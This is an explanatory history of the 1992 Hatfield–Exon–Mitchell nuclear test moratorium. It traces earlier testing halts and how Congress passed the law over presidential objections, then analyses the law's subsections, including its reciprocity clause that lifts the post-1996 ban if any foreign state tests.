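# The 1992 Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell nuclear test moratorium and its reciprocity clause

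## What was nuclear testing for, and how had countries tried to stop it before 1992?

President George H. W. Bush signed the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, section 507 of Public Law 102-377, on 2 October 1992. It stopped American nuclear weapon tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more after that, and barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. Members of Congress proposed it in response to a testing halt that the Soviet Union had declared in October 1991, according to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) by von Hippel, a physicist and former White House adviser.

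A nuclear testing moratorium is a halt to testing that a state adopts by its own decision or law, without a treaty requiring it. A reciprocity clause makes that halt depend on a rival's restraint, and the event that ends the halt is called the trigger. The ideas of a moratorium and a reciprocity clause were both more than thirty years old by 1992.

### What a test explosion establishes

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to measure what happens. For one test that the American laboratories prepared in 1993 but never carried out, workers in Nevada drilled a hole eight feet wide and 1,600 feet deep and hung a rack of instruments in a tower above it, ready to be lowered with the warhead.

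Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021), which designed the first atomic bombs, says that most American nuclear tests were done to design new weapons. Designers adjusted the yield (the explosive force) or tried to get more of it from the same material. Only "a handful" of tests checked the reliability of weapons already in the stockpile. According to the Pentagon's handbook, as summarised by NTI (2023), a non-profit group working on nuclear threats, tests also confirmed suspected faults in fielded weapons and certified the changes meant to correct them.

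Tests also checked warhead safety. Designers make American warheads "one-point safe", meaning that if the chemical explosive around the plutonium core goes off at a single point, in a plane crash for instance, the core does not compress evenly enough to produce a nuclear explosion. Other tests, called effects tests, exposed equipment to a nuclear blast. In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President John F. Kennedy ranked these first among his reasons for testing, because nobody knew whether American radars and communications would keep working after a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

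President Ronald Reagan argued that testing was needed to keep weapons reliable (Reagan Library, 1986). The safety device on the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile had once failed to release, and he said that most of the sea-based deterrent would have been useless without the tests that helped to fix it. According to Los Alamos, however, such checks were a small part of the testing programme, so a halt mainly affected new designs. Kennedy also pointed out that a country that stopped testing could not match the gains of one that continued.

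The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) gives totals of 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France and 45 each for Britain and China.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1974, and the promise to states without the bomb

Most early nuclear tests took place in the open air. In 1954 an American explosion of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT) contaminated the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and that April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" on testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* (2025). The United States held its first underground test in September 1957, in a Nevada tunnel. Burying the explosion kept most of the fallout in the ground, but it also made the test harder to tell from an earthquake.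 Negotiations for a complete ban failed because of this difficulty.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's account of these talks, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and spoke of eight to ten visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had at times accepted two or three, but in July 1963 he withdrew even those. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests they could monitor from outside the testing country. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963. American officials had begun preparing larger underground tests that August, before the Senate voted.

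The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990. The 1963 treaty had already banned tests everywhere except underground, so an American law that banned underground tests would ban all American tests.

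States without nuclear weapons had their own claim to a full ban. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), they gave up the right to acquire such weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and undertook, in Article VI, to negotiate towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament. The preamble recalls the aim of "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time", but it only states purposes and sets no deadline, so the NPT did not itself oblige anyone to stop testing. Still, a ban was one of the few parts of the bargain that outsiders could check, because they could tell whether the explosions had stopped. It would also keep the five powers from improving weapons that the other states had renounced.

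American, British and Soviet negotiators came close to agreeing on a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980. The talks failed after President Jimmy Carter gave way to the argument that existing warheads needed further tests, and after relations with Moscow collapsed over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1988 six non-aligned countries asked for a conference to turn the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty into a complete ban. The conference met in January 1991, but the nuclear powers blocked the change.

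### The moratorium of 1958–61

The first halt began on 31 March 1958, when the Soviet Union, having just completed a series of tests, announced that it would stop. Cumming, the State Department's intelligence chief, judged in *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* that Moscow knew of the American tests scheduled for that summer and was "exploiting a normal interval between Soviet tests for political purposes". The West tested as planned, and Khrushchev declared that this released him from his pledge to stop.

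On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for one year from the opening of test ban talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October and the United States stopped testing that day, but the Soviet Union continued. On 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower announced that the Soviet explosions relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would continue to refrain from testing "for the time being". The Soviet Union soon stopped testing too.

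The terms of the voluntary moratorium loosened over time. In August 1959, the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported from Moscow that the Soviet government had pledged not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed. That December, Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). He said the United States was now free to test and promised only to announce any resumption beforehand. Six weeks later France, a Western power that had never tested before, exploded its first bomb in Algeria. The Soviet pledge, as the agency reported it, did not make clear whether a French test would count as a Western resumption, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing then.

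By 1961 both governments were considering a return to testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume, and a panel of experts advised Kennedy to do so if the Geneva talks made no timely progress. The Soviet Union resumed first, announcing its decision on 30 August and starting tests on 1 September. It set off more than 40 explosions in about two months, one of which Kennedy put at 58 megatons. In an intelligence estimate, the CIA (1961) judged that the crisis over Berlin had "almost certainly" played a major part in the decision. The Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, said instead that the United States was ahead in weapons and the Soviet Union could not let it stay ahead.

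When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it broke its own promise to wait until the West did, since neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. American presidents later described this as the breaking of an agreement, but Washington had declared itself free to test twenty months before the Soviet resumption.

After three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first American test took place on 15 September, according to an online history of the Nevada tests by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Atmospheric tests did not resume until 25 April 1962. Reagan later said that the country had needed more than a year to restore its test facilities. This is compatible with the September date, because a laboratory can fire one underground shot within days and still be many months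 from a full programme. The Soviet Union had the advantage because it had planned its exit from the moratorium and had its first test series ready when it left.

In his address of March 1962, Kennedy said that the United States, knowing what the Soviet Union had gained by secret preparation, should "never" again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected the obvious remedy of keeping American preparations in constant readiness, which his government had studied and found impossible. Good scientists would not stay with an experiment that might never take place, he said, and large laboratories could not sit waiting "for some other nation to break an agreement". Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision at the time, and he did not hold strictly to this position. In January 1963, his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) postponed tests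 while talks were going on and gave an assurance that the country was keeping itself ready to resume. He evidently found a pause of some weeks tolerable, but he again refused an indefinite one.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

Only the Soviet Union took part in the next attempt. On 29 July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Soviet envoy Safronchuk (1985) sent the text to the United Nations in his *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing.

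The United States declined. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, Reagan first said that the country lagged behind in sophisticated weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up. He invited Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada instead. In a December statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the White House said that the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961 with about 40 explosions in a few weeks, and concluded that moratoria could not be relied on for security. It added that the United States needed to test its deterrent for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons.

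Gorbachev continued the moratorium anyway and kept extending it. In March 1986 he promised not to test "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States tested in April, and a day later the Soviet government said it was no longer bound by its commitment, according to the same newspaper's *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. But it did not resume testing, and in August Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of the year.

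In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), five senior officials proposed to the party's Central Committee how to end the Soviet testing moratorium. They said it had been of great political value, but that the United States had meanwhile carried out 23 tests and further abstention might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would appear to have forced the decision, and to conduct roughly as many tests as before, to preserve the goodwill. They chose the days for the announcement because the Western press covered world events most fully at the end of the week. The United States tested in early February and the Soviet Union later that month. By then a Soviet spokesman counted 26 American explosions,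 four of them unannounced, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A-Test Not Part of Series and Not Aimed at Perfecting a New Weapon* (1987).

The condition on the Soviet testing halt was partly a matter of presentation. The Soviet government went about a year and a half without testing, and got nothing in return from the United States, because it valued the effect on Western opinion, which von Hippel considers substantial. Pressure from the Soviet military ended the halt.

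### The halt of 1990–92

Public protest did much to bring about the last Soviet halt in testing. In February 1989, an underground test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, leaked radioactive material into the air. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement against the site that same month, and the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for the year. The site formally closed on 29 August 1991. The Soviet Union had by then moved testing to Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, where it carried out one more test, its last, on 24 October 1990.

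Accounts differ over when the Soviet moratorium began. The Congressional Research Service dates it to October 1990, when the last Soviet test took place, while von Hippel dates it to October 1991, when Moscow made a public commitment. On 30 September 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Calls for End to All Nuclear Testing* that an "undeclared moratorium" was already in effect. A Soviet record at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows that Moscow declared a one-year moratorium from 5 October 1991.

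Gorbachev called on the other nuclear powers to follow. Bush had already told him by telephone on 27 September, "We're reluctant on testing," according to a record also published by the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, extended the commitment in June 1992. France had announced its own halt on 8 April. The United States was still testing, and Britain, which had no test site of its own, relied on the US site in Nevada.

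Nobody could say how long the new halt would last, and the earlier ones were little guide. Eisenhower in 1958 and Gorbachev in 1986 had each declared himself free to resume testing but continued to refrain. Khrushchev resumed in 1961, although the condition he had set, a return to testing by the West, had not clearly been met. A leader can waive, reword or forget a condition he has announced, so a rival who knows this learns little from the announcement. Kennedy's remedy had been a treaty with inspectors, but after 34 years of intermittent negotiation no treaty covered underground tests below 150 kilotons. Without one, it was unclear what could sustain a voluntary halt that either side could leave at any time.

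## How did Congress pass a test moratorium that the President opposed?

Congress can force a President to halt testing by writing the halt into a spending law, because the executive may not spend money for a purpose that Congress has forbidden. Congress had used this method in the 1980s to halt tests of a different weapon.

### Conditional limits in the 1980s

In September 1985 an American fighter aircraft launched a missile that destroyed a satellite. That December, in the annual defence appropriations act, Congress barred further tests of the missile against objects in space. The ban would end if the President certified, in a formal finding reported to Congress, that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon against an object in space after 3 October 1985.

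The Soviet Union had promised in 1983 not to be the first to put antisatellite weapons into space. It did not test one, so President Reagan could not certify a Soviet test. The Air Force fired its antisatellite missile twice more in 1986 but aimed it at stars, which the wording of the ban allowed. Congress renewed the ban, and the Pentagon abandoned the missile in 1988.

In August 1986, while Gorbachev's test moratorium was still in effect, the House of Representatives voted to bar American nuclear tests above one kiloton during 1987, provided that the Soviet Union kept to the same limit and accepted foreign monitoring equipment on its territory. House negotiators dropped the provision that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik. In return, Reagan promised to seek the Senate's consent to two treaties from the 1970s that capped tests at 150 kilotons.

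The House passed similar limits in later years, but none became law. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported in August 1992 that the House had "regularly" approved such language, but its supporters had never found a majority in the Senate. A defence act passed in 1991 only required the President to report on a schedule for resuming test talks with Moscow. Bush sent that report with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on a Schedule for Resumption* (1992) on 30 September 1992, two days before he signed the moratorium into law.

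### The House acts in June 1992

Supporters of a moratorium first wrote a separate bill, the Nuclear Testing Moratorium Act. According to the Congressional Record's *Arms Control* index for 1992, a member had its text printed on 10 April, two days after France announced its halt to testing. A President who opposed the moratorium could easily veto a bill that dealt only with testing, because he would lose nothing else. The moratorium advanced once its supporters attached it to two large bills that the government needed.

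One route was the yearly defence authorization bill, which sets policy and spending ceilings for the armed forces. On 4 June, Mike Kopetski, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed an amendment to it that would stop American tests for one year. The President could end the halt by certifying that a former Soviet republic had tested in that time. The House adopted the amendment by 237 votes to 167, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), part of the environmental group's scorecard of votes in Congress.

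The other was the appropriations bill for energy and water projects. A testing clause fit naturally there because the bill gave the Department of Energy, which builds and tests American warheads, about $4.5 billion for weapons work. The text that the Appropriations Committee reported on 11 June, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H Rept 102 555*, contained a one-year halt in section 507. It barred spending any federal money on an explosive nuclear weapons test, including money from other laws and other years, so the department could not pay for a test with leftover funds. Here too the halt would end early only if the President certified a test, this time by "any of the independent states of the former Soviet Union".

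The House was responding to Moscow's restraint, and under Kopetski's amendment only a nuclear test by a former Soviet state could release the United States from the moratorium. This condition applied to Kazakhstan, where the closed Semipalatinsk site lay, as well as Russia. It did not apply to China, which had exploded a large device on 21 May, two weeks before the House voted on the amendment.

On 16 June, the administration objected to the moratorium in the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1992). It argued that underground testing kept the nuclear deterrent credible, and that a moratorium would delay safety improvements and prevent checks on the reliability of existing weapons. It also complained that the committee had cut $166 million from the President's request for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, and warned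 against an amendment that might remove all of the project's money. The President therefore wanted the bill to drop the moratorium and give the collider more money, which gave the moratorium's supporters some protection against a veto.

Boris Yeltsin addressed a joint meeting of Congress the next day. According to the Congressional Record index, the House record for that date also includes letters on the moratorium from Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, Energy Secretary James Watkins and the National Security Council.

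### The Senate vote of 3 August

In July Bush adopted his own testing policy, which limited the purpose, number and yield of American tests but set no date for testing to end. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Testing Moratorium Act, S. 2064, and other nuclear testing issues* (1992) records a 23 July hearing on the Senate's moratorium bill.

When the energy bill reached the Senate floor, Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, offered an amendment with two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and the majority leader, George Mitchell of Maine. The House had proposed a one-year halt, after which the President could have tested as before. The amendment shortened the halt to nine months but allowed only a limited number of tests after it, and ended testing permanently after 30 September 1996.

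The Senate settled the bill's most disputed parts in two votes on 3 August. It voted 62 to 32 to set aside a proposal to limit spending on the super collider (roll call 166), according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446* (1992). It then adopted the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment by 68 to 26 (roll call 167). Fifty-one Democrats and 17 Republicans voted for the amendment, and three Democrats and 23 Republicans voted against it. More than two-fifths of the Republicans who voted opposed Bush's position.

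The Los Angeles Times attributed the size of the majority partly to Sam Nunn of Georgia, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn announced that he would vote for the limits despite doubts about some details. The newspaper also saw the Republican split as a sign of the President's declining influence over his party. Bush was then running for re-election against Bill Clinton, who favoured fewer tests and then a complete ban. Kopetski said in September that the collapse of the Soviet Union had "forced the deciding votes".

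Aaron Tovish, whose organisation had worked to turn the 1963 treaty into a complete ban, called the vote "the beginning of the end for nuclear testing" in an interview in *Test Ban?* (Spencer, 1992).

### The arguments

Mitchell told the Senate that an American halt would be a fitting response to the Russian and French moratoria. It would also "help buttress Yeltsin against the military men" who wanted to rebuild the Russian arsenal. The end of Gorbachev's moratorium gave this argument some support, because continued American testing had weakened the advocates of restraint in Moscow then and could do so again.

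Exon argued that a comprehensive test ban was "the key to nuclear non-proliferation" and thought an agreement was within reach if the United States led. His support mattered because he chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on strategic forces, a position Mitchell pointed out when answering the administration's objections. Mitchell added that every Democrat on Nunn's committee favoured phasing out tests fairly soon.

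Opponents argued that the arsenal's safety and reliability depended on testing. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who managed the bill on the floor, read a letter in which Cheney called the legislation "irresponsible". The administration believed that without tests, the laboratories could not introduce safer designs or be sure that existing warheads would work.

The League of Conservation Voters replied that safety had become the chief justification for testing only when the arms race ended. American weapons were already designed not to explode by accident, and in 45 years of accidents none had produced a nuclear explosion. The group also thought the chance of an accident scattering plutonium was too small to justify spending billions of dollars on safer warheads. The accident record supports the claim about plutonium less well than the claim about nuclear explosions, because crashes of American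 bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 did scatter plutonium. New designs could reduce that risk, but the laboratories wanted to test them before trusting them.

The amendment allowed up to 15 tests before the final cut-off, mainly for safety, so its sponsors did not have to win the argument about safety. Bush's July policy also accepted limits on testing. By August, the two sides therefore disagreed less about how much to test in the next few years than about whether testing should ever stop. Hatfield asked the Senate, "Are we really locked into the proposition that testing goes on in ..." The administration's answer was yes, for as long as the country relied on nuclear deterrence.

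### September: a second Senate vote and final passage

Nunn gave his support but said in August that the defence authorization bill would change some of the limits. He appeared to favour delaying the final ban until 1997 or 1998. If enacted after the energy bill, the defence bill could have overridden it with a later date.

This probably explains why Hatfield brought the moratorium to a vote again. The Congressional Record's *Votes in Senate* index lists a Hatfield amendment to the defence bill on a testing moratorium on 18 September, three days after the Record printed the negotiated text of the energy bill. The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, a web page on the law, gives a Senate vote of 55 to 40 without a date. That may be the September vote, since the August result was different and the Senate gave its final approval by voice. If so, support had fallen below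 two-thirds since August.

On 24 September the House accepted the Senate's testing provision by 224 votes to 151, and the Senate then sent the energy bill to the White House. The House had given up its own version, a shorter moratorium that gave the President more discretion, for one that would end testing altogether.

### Why Bush signed

A President's veto stands unless two-thirds of the members voting in each house override it. The Senate's 68 votes in August would have been enough. The House's 224 votes in September fell 26 short of two-thirds, so Bush could expect a veto to stand if the House divided as before. He was also willing to use the veto. The Senate upheld his vetoes of a voter registration bill on 22 September and of a bill on relations with China on 1 October, the day before he signed the moratorium.

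The bill that contained the testing limits also funded the super collider in Texas, a state that Bush needed for re-election in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill* cites an anonymous senior Republican, who said that the administration had abruptly decided on 24 September to accept the limits, partly because the Democrats had added them to this bill. The source said that the project made a veto politically untenable. The final bill gave the collider $517 million, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Energy and Water Bill Conference Report* (1992). On 30 September the institute still thought a veto possible.

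Bush signed the bill on the morning of 2 October, a month before the election. In *Remarks on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) welcomed staff from the collider laboratory and greeted people watching in Texas. He spoke of at least 7,000 jobs and 23,000 contracts, and thanked those who had fought off attempts to cancel the project. A veto would have reopened that fight in the last weeks of the campaign. The collider had helped the testing limits become law, and the limits remained in force after Congress cancelled it the following year.

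In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called section 507 "highly objectionable" because it restricted the number and purpose of tests and made American testing "dependent on actions by another country" rather than on U.S. security needs. He wanted a small number of tests to continue whatever other countries did.

Whether the second objection holds depends on what tests are for. If a country tests to check its warheads for faults, foreign tests have no bearing on whether it needs to test, because a warhead can develop a fault whether or not rivals are testing. If it tests to keep up with rivals' designs, a condition based on their tests makes sense. Bush defended testing as a way to find faults, so his objection was consistent. But Los Alamos says that most American tests had served new designs, and to that extent the condition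 fitted the past purpose of testing better than his argument did.

The statement also shows that Bush accepted the limits as binding. He said he would interpret two other sections of the act narrowly, on constitutional grounds, but he made no such claim about section 507. Instead, he said he would "work for new legislation" to permit the tests he wanted. He lost the election in November, and Congress never passed such a law.

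### How the trigger widened

The House had made the American halt depend on the conduct of the former Soviet states. The enacted clause, now *50 USC 2530*, bars underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The table compares the triggers, including that of the anti-satellite ban, which was the earlier model.

| Text | American restraint | Whose test would end it | Did the President have to certify it? |
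|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite bar, December 1985 | No tests of the missile against objects in space | The Soviet Union | Yes |
| Kopetski amendment, 4 June 1992 | No nuclear tests for one year | Any former Soviet republic | Yes |
| House energy bill, 11 June 1992 | No nuclear tests for one year | Any independent state of the former Soviet Union | Yes |
| Senate amendment, 3 August 1992 | No nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 | Accounts differ | Neither account mentions it |
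| Enacted law, 2 October 1992 | No underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 | Any foreign state | No |

Two accounts of the August amendment differ on whose tests would lift the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times, a test by Russia "or any other country" would lift it. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992) names only the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association most former Soviet republics had formed in December 1991.

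The newspaper is probably right. It described the House and Senate triggers separately in the same article and gave them different scope. It also reported in September that the House had accepted "a Senate provision", and the provision that became law refers to any foreign state. Unless negotiators changed those words, the Senate had already voted for them in August. The Commonwealth is also an unlikely name for a careful drafter to choose, because it was an association of states with no test programme of its own. The scorecard may have used it as shorthand for the former Soviet Union. If the newspaper is right, the sponsors widened the trigger before 3 August, while the amendment was still in the Senate.

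Thomas Graham was general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government body that negotiated arms treaties, when the law passed. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, he recalls that earlier drafts used the word "Russia" and that the sponsors broadened the wording as a concession to the White House. He says officials there hoped China would test after the United States had used up its 15 permitted tests, which would free the United States to continue testing.

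The surviving texts confirm that the trigger was widened, but the account of the motive depends on Graham's memory, which is imprecise on some details. He quotes the law as saying "another nation", and he describes China in early 1993 as not having tested for several years, although it had tested twice in 1992. He also cites no document for the White House's hopes. Still, his explanation fits the situation in 1992. Russia and France were refraining from tests and Britain depended on the Nevada site, so China was the only recognised nuclear power likely to set off the wider trigger.

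Bush's criticism of the condition does not contradict Graham. Bush wanted no ban at all, but he could still have preferred one that more countries could end by testing. The concession did not win over the administration, which opposed the amendment until the day the bill passed. It may have reassured senators who did not want the United States to refrain from testing while China tested, though Graham does not say so.

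The change weakened the link to Moscow that Mitchell had stressed. Under the House text, Russia and its neighbours could keep the United States from testing for the year by not testing themselves. Under the final text, a Chinese test after September 1996 would lift the ban even if Russia did not test. The final text also left out the certification that both House texts and the anti-satellite bar had required, so the ban could end without the President formally finding that a foreign test had taken place.

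## What does the law say, and how does its reciprocity clause work?

The law fills about two pages near the end of a spending act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), and has eight subsections. Subsections (a) to (e) stop American nuclear tests for nine months and then allow a few under conditions. Subsection (f), the reciprocity clause, bans testing after September 1996 unless a foreign state tests. Subsection (g) explains how to count days, and (h) defines a term.

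### The bar on spending and the nine-month halt

Subsection (a) allows federal money for a test of "a nuclear explosive device" only if section 507 permits that test. A rule in a spending act normally expires at the end of the fiscal year. Congress avoided this by adding the word "hereafter" and by covering money from any other act or fiscal year, as the House's text did.

Subsection (b) bars any underground test after 30 September 1992 and before 1 July 1993. The last US test before the halt took place on 23 September, nine days before Bush signed the law.

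This halt had no exceptions. The House's version would have let the President end it early by certifying that a former Soviet state had conducted a nuclear test. Under the enacted law, a foreign test could neither shorten the halt nor increase the number of American tests allowed between 1993 and 1996. Bush's complaint that American testing would depend on another country's actions therefore applied only to the ban that began after September 1996.

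### When the first test could have taken place

Subsection (c) covers the period from 1 July 1993 to the end of 1996. It allows an underground test only if the President has sent Congress an annual report on testing, 90 days have passed since then, and Congress has not passed a joint resolution of disapproval in that time. The test must also fall within the period the report covers.

The President had to submit the first report by 1 March 1993. Ninety days from that date ended on 30 May, a month before the halt expired. Subsection (g) does not count days when either house has adjourned for more than three days, but the extra month was enough to cover ordinary spring recesses. A President who reported on time could therefore have held the first test on 1 July 1993.

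A late report from the President would have delayed testing. He had to report by 2 April to allow a test on 1 July, even if Congress took no recess. If he had reported on 1 July, the earliest possible test date would have been 29 September, or about a month later if Congress took its usual August break.

The law set no penalty for missing a deadline. It allowed no tests without a report, so a President who did not want to test could avoid testing by not submitting one.

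The reports also divided the remaining time into periods. Each report after the first covered the federal fiscal year (1 October to 30 September) following the one in which the President submitted it.

| Report due by | Period covered | Most tests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1993 | 1 July 1993 at the earliest, to 30 September 1994 | 5 |
| 1 March 1994 | 1 October 1994 to 30 September 1995 | 5 |
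| 1 March 1995 | 1 October 1995 to 30 September 1996 | 5 |
| 1 March 1996 | 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997 | None, unless a foreign state tested |

The law allowed at most five tests in any report period and 15 over the four fiscal years from 1993 to 1996. Only three periods fell before the final ban, so the United States could reach 15 only by conducting five tests in each. It could not carry unused tests forward, so if it did no testing in the first period, it could conduct at most ten.

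### Which tests the law allowed

Subsection (d) lists what the annual report had to contain. Two items concerned the end of testing: a schedule for resuming talks with Russia on testing, and a plan for a multilateral comprehensive ban "on or before September 30, 1996". A President who wanted to test therefore had to give Congress a plan for stopping in the same report. The law's own ban on American tests would begin on 1 October 1996, the day after that deadline, whether or not other countries had agreed to a treaty.

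The other items tied each test to a safety improvement in an existing warhead. The President had to state how many warheads of each type would remain in the active stockpile on 30 September 1996 and describe their safety features. He then had to weigh the costs and benefits of adding modern safety features to each warhead and present a plan for adding them. He had to do this before he could assess how many tests were "necessary in order to ensure the safety" of the modified warheads and schedule them at the Nevada site. If the analysis showed that a change was not worth its cost, he could not use the report to justify a test for it.

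Subsection (h) lists three modern safety features:

- Insensitive high explosive is a chemical explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, for example in a crash.
- A fire-resistant pit is a plutonium core inside a metal shell that withstands burning aircraft fuel, so that a fire is less likely to spread plutonium.
- An enhanced detonation safety system keeps stray electricity, such as a lightning strike, away from the detonators.

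Subsection (e) allowed the United States to test only devices that already contained such features under the President's plan, and only the number and types of devices listed in the report. This ruled out tests of new designs, which had been the main use of testing, as well as effects tests.

One of the two exceptions let the President order one test per report period of the reliability of a weapon without the new safety features. He had to certify within the first 60 days of the period that the test was "vital to the national security interests of the United States". Congress then had 60 days to disapprove.

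This timetable suited tests planned in advance better than tests prompted by a newly discovered fault. If the first period began on 1 July 1993, the President had until the end of August to certify. If the laboratories found a fault that September, he had to wait for the next period, which began in October 1994, and then for Congress's 60 days. A test could not take place until about December 1994, some 15 months after the discovery.

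The other exception was for Britain. The President could let it carry out one test in the United States in each period if he judged this to be in the American national interest. Each British test counted towards the American maximum.

Under Section 507, all five tests in a period could be safety tests, and the President did not have to use the exceptions for reliability and British tests. Some later accounts wrongly give the quota as three safety tests, one reliability test and one British test a year. The section is less clear about whether a reliability test counted towards the maximum of five, because only the passage on British tests mentions counting towards it. The total is usually given as 15, which includes any reliability tests, but a strict reader could add one reliability test to each period's five and reach 18.

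### Why Congress's power to object was weak

Congress could stop the tests proposed in a report by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within 90 days. Both houses had to pass the resolution, which then went to the President for signature like any other bill. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by a vote of its chambers alone.

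A President who had just asked for the tests would almost certainly veto a resolution against them. Even the House majority that accepted the testing limits in September 1992 was too small to override a veto.

Other details made disapproval even harder. Subsection (d) prescribed a resolution that rejected the President's whole report, so Congress could not use it to reject individual tests. The law also set no timetable for a vote, so a committee could hold the resolution, or a minority of senators could filibuster it, until the 90 days ran out.

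If Congress did nothing, the tests could go ahead. If the law had required a joint resolution of approval, inaction would have blocked the tests, and the President would have needed to find a majority. Under the 1992 law, Congress had more influence through its power over spending, which it had used to pass section 507.

### The final ban and its trigger

Subsection (f) prohibits the United States from testing nuclear weapons underground after 30 September 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one does, the clause lifts "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing".

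The start of this ban overlaps with subsection (c), which allows tests until 1 January 1997. A test in the last three months of 1996 had to satisfy both provisions, so on the ordinary reading, none was lawful unless a foreign state had tested first.

It is less clear which rules would have applied after a foreign test in those months. The clause might have removed every limit in section 507, or it might have lifted only its own ban, leaving the report and the 90-day wait in force until the end of December. In the second case, the restrictions in (e) on the type of test could have lasted even longer, because a report submitted in 1996 would have covered the year to 30 September 1997. The mismatch looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. It had no practical effect because no confirmed foreign test took place in that year.

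**A nuclear test by any foreign state lifts the ban.** The state does not have to be a rival or an existing nuclear power. A French test in the Pacific would have lifted the ban just as a Chinese one would, and so would a new nuclear power's first test. Read literally, the clause even covers a British test in Nevada, which could take place only with American permission.

**Only a foreign test after 30 September 1996 could lift the American ban.** China and France could test before then without affecting it. The law did not limit other countries' tests, but it gave their governments an incentive to finish them before the deadline.

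The reciprocity clause, subsection (f), does not assign anyone to decide whether a test has happened. The House texts had left that decision to the President, and subsection (e) requires certification before a reliability test, so Congress was familiar with such requirements but did not include one in (f).

This makes little difference for an announced explosion that seismographs around the world have recorded. But suppose instruments pick up a small tremor near a foreign test site, and American intelligence agencies disagree about its cause. If the law required certification, the ban would stay in force until the President signed a finding, and Congress would know when it ended and whom to question about the evidence. Under (f), the ban ended at the moment of the tremor only if it was a test, and the law provides no procedure for settling whether it was. A President who wanted to test could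 act on his own reading of the intelligence without submitting a formal finding to Congress.

Certification also has the drawback of letting a President who opposes testing keep the ban in force after an obvious foreign test by declining to certify it. Under (f) he cannot keep the ban in force. He can still choose not to test, but he can no longer tell his generals or the laboratories that the law forbids it.

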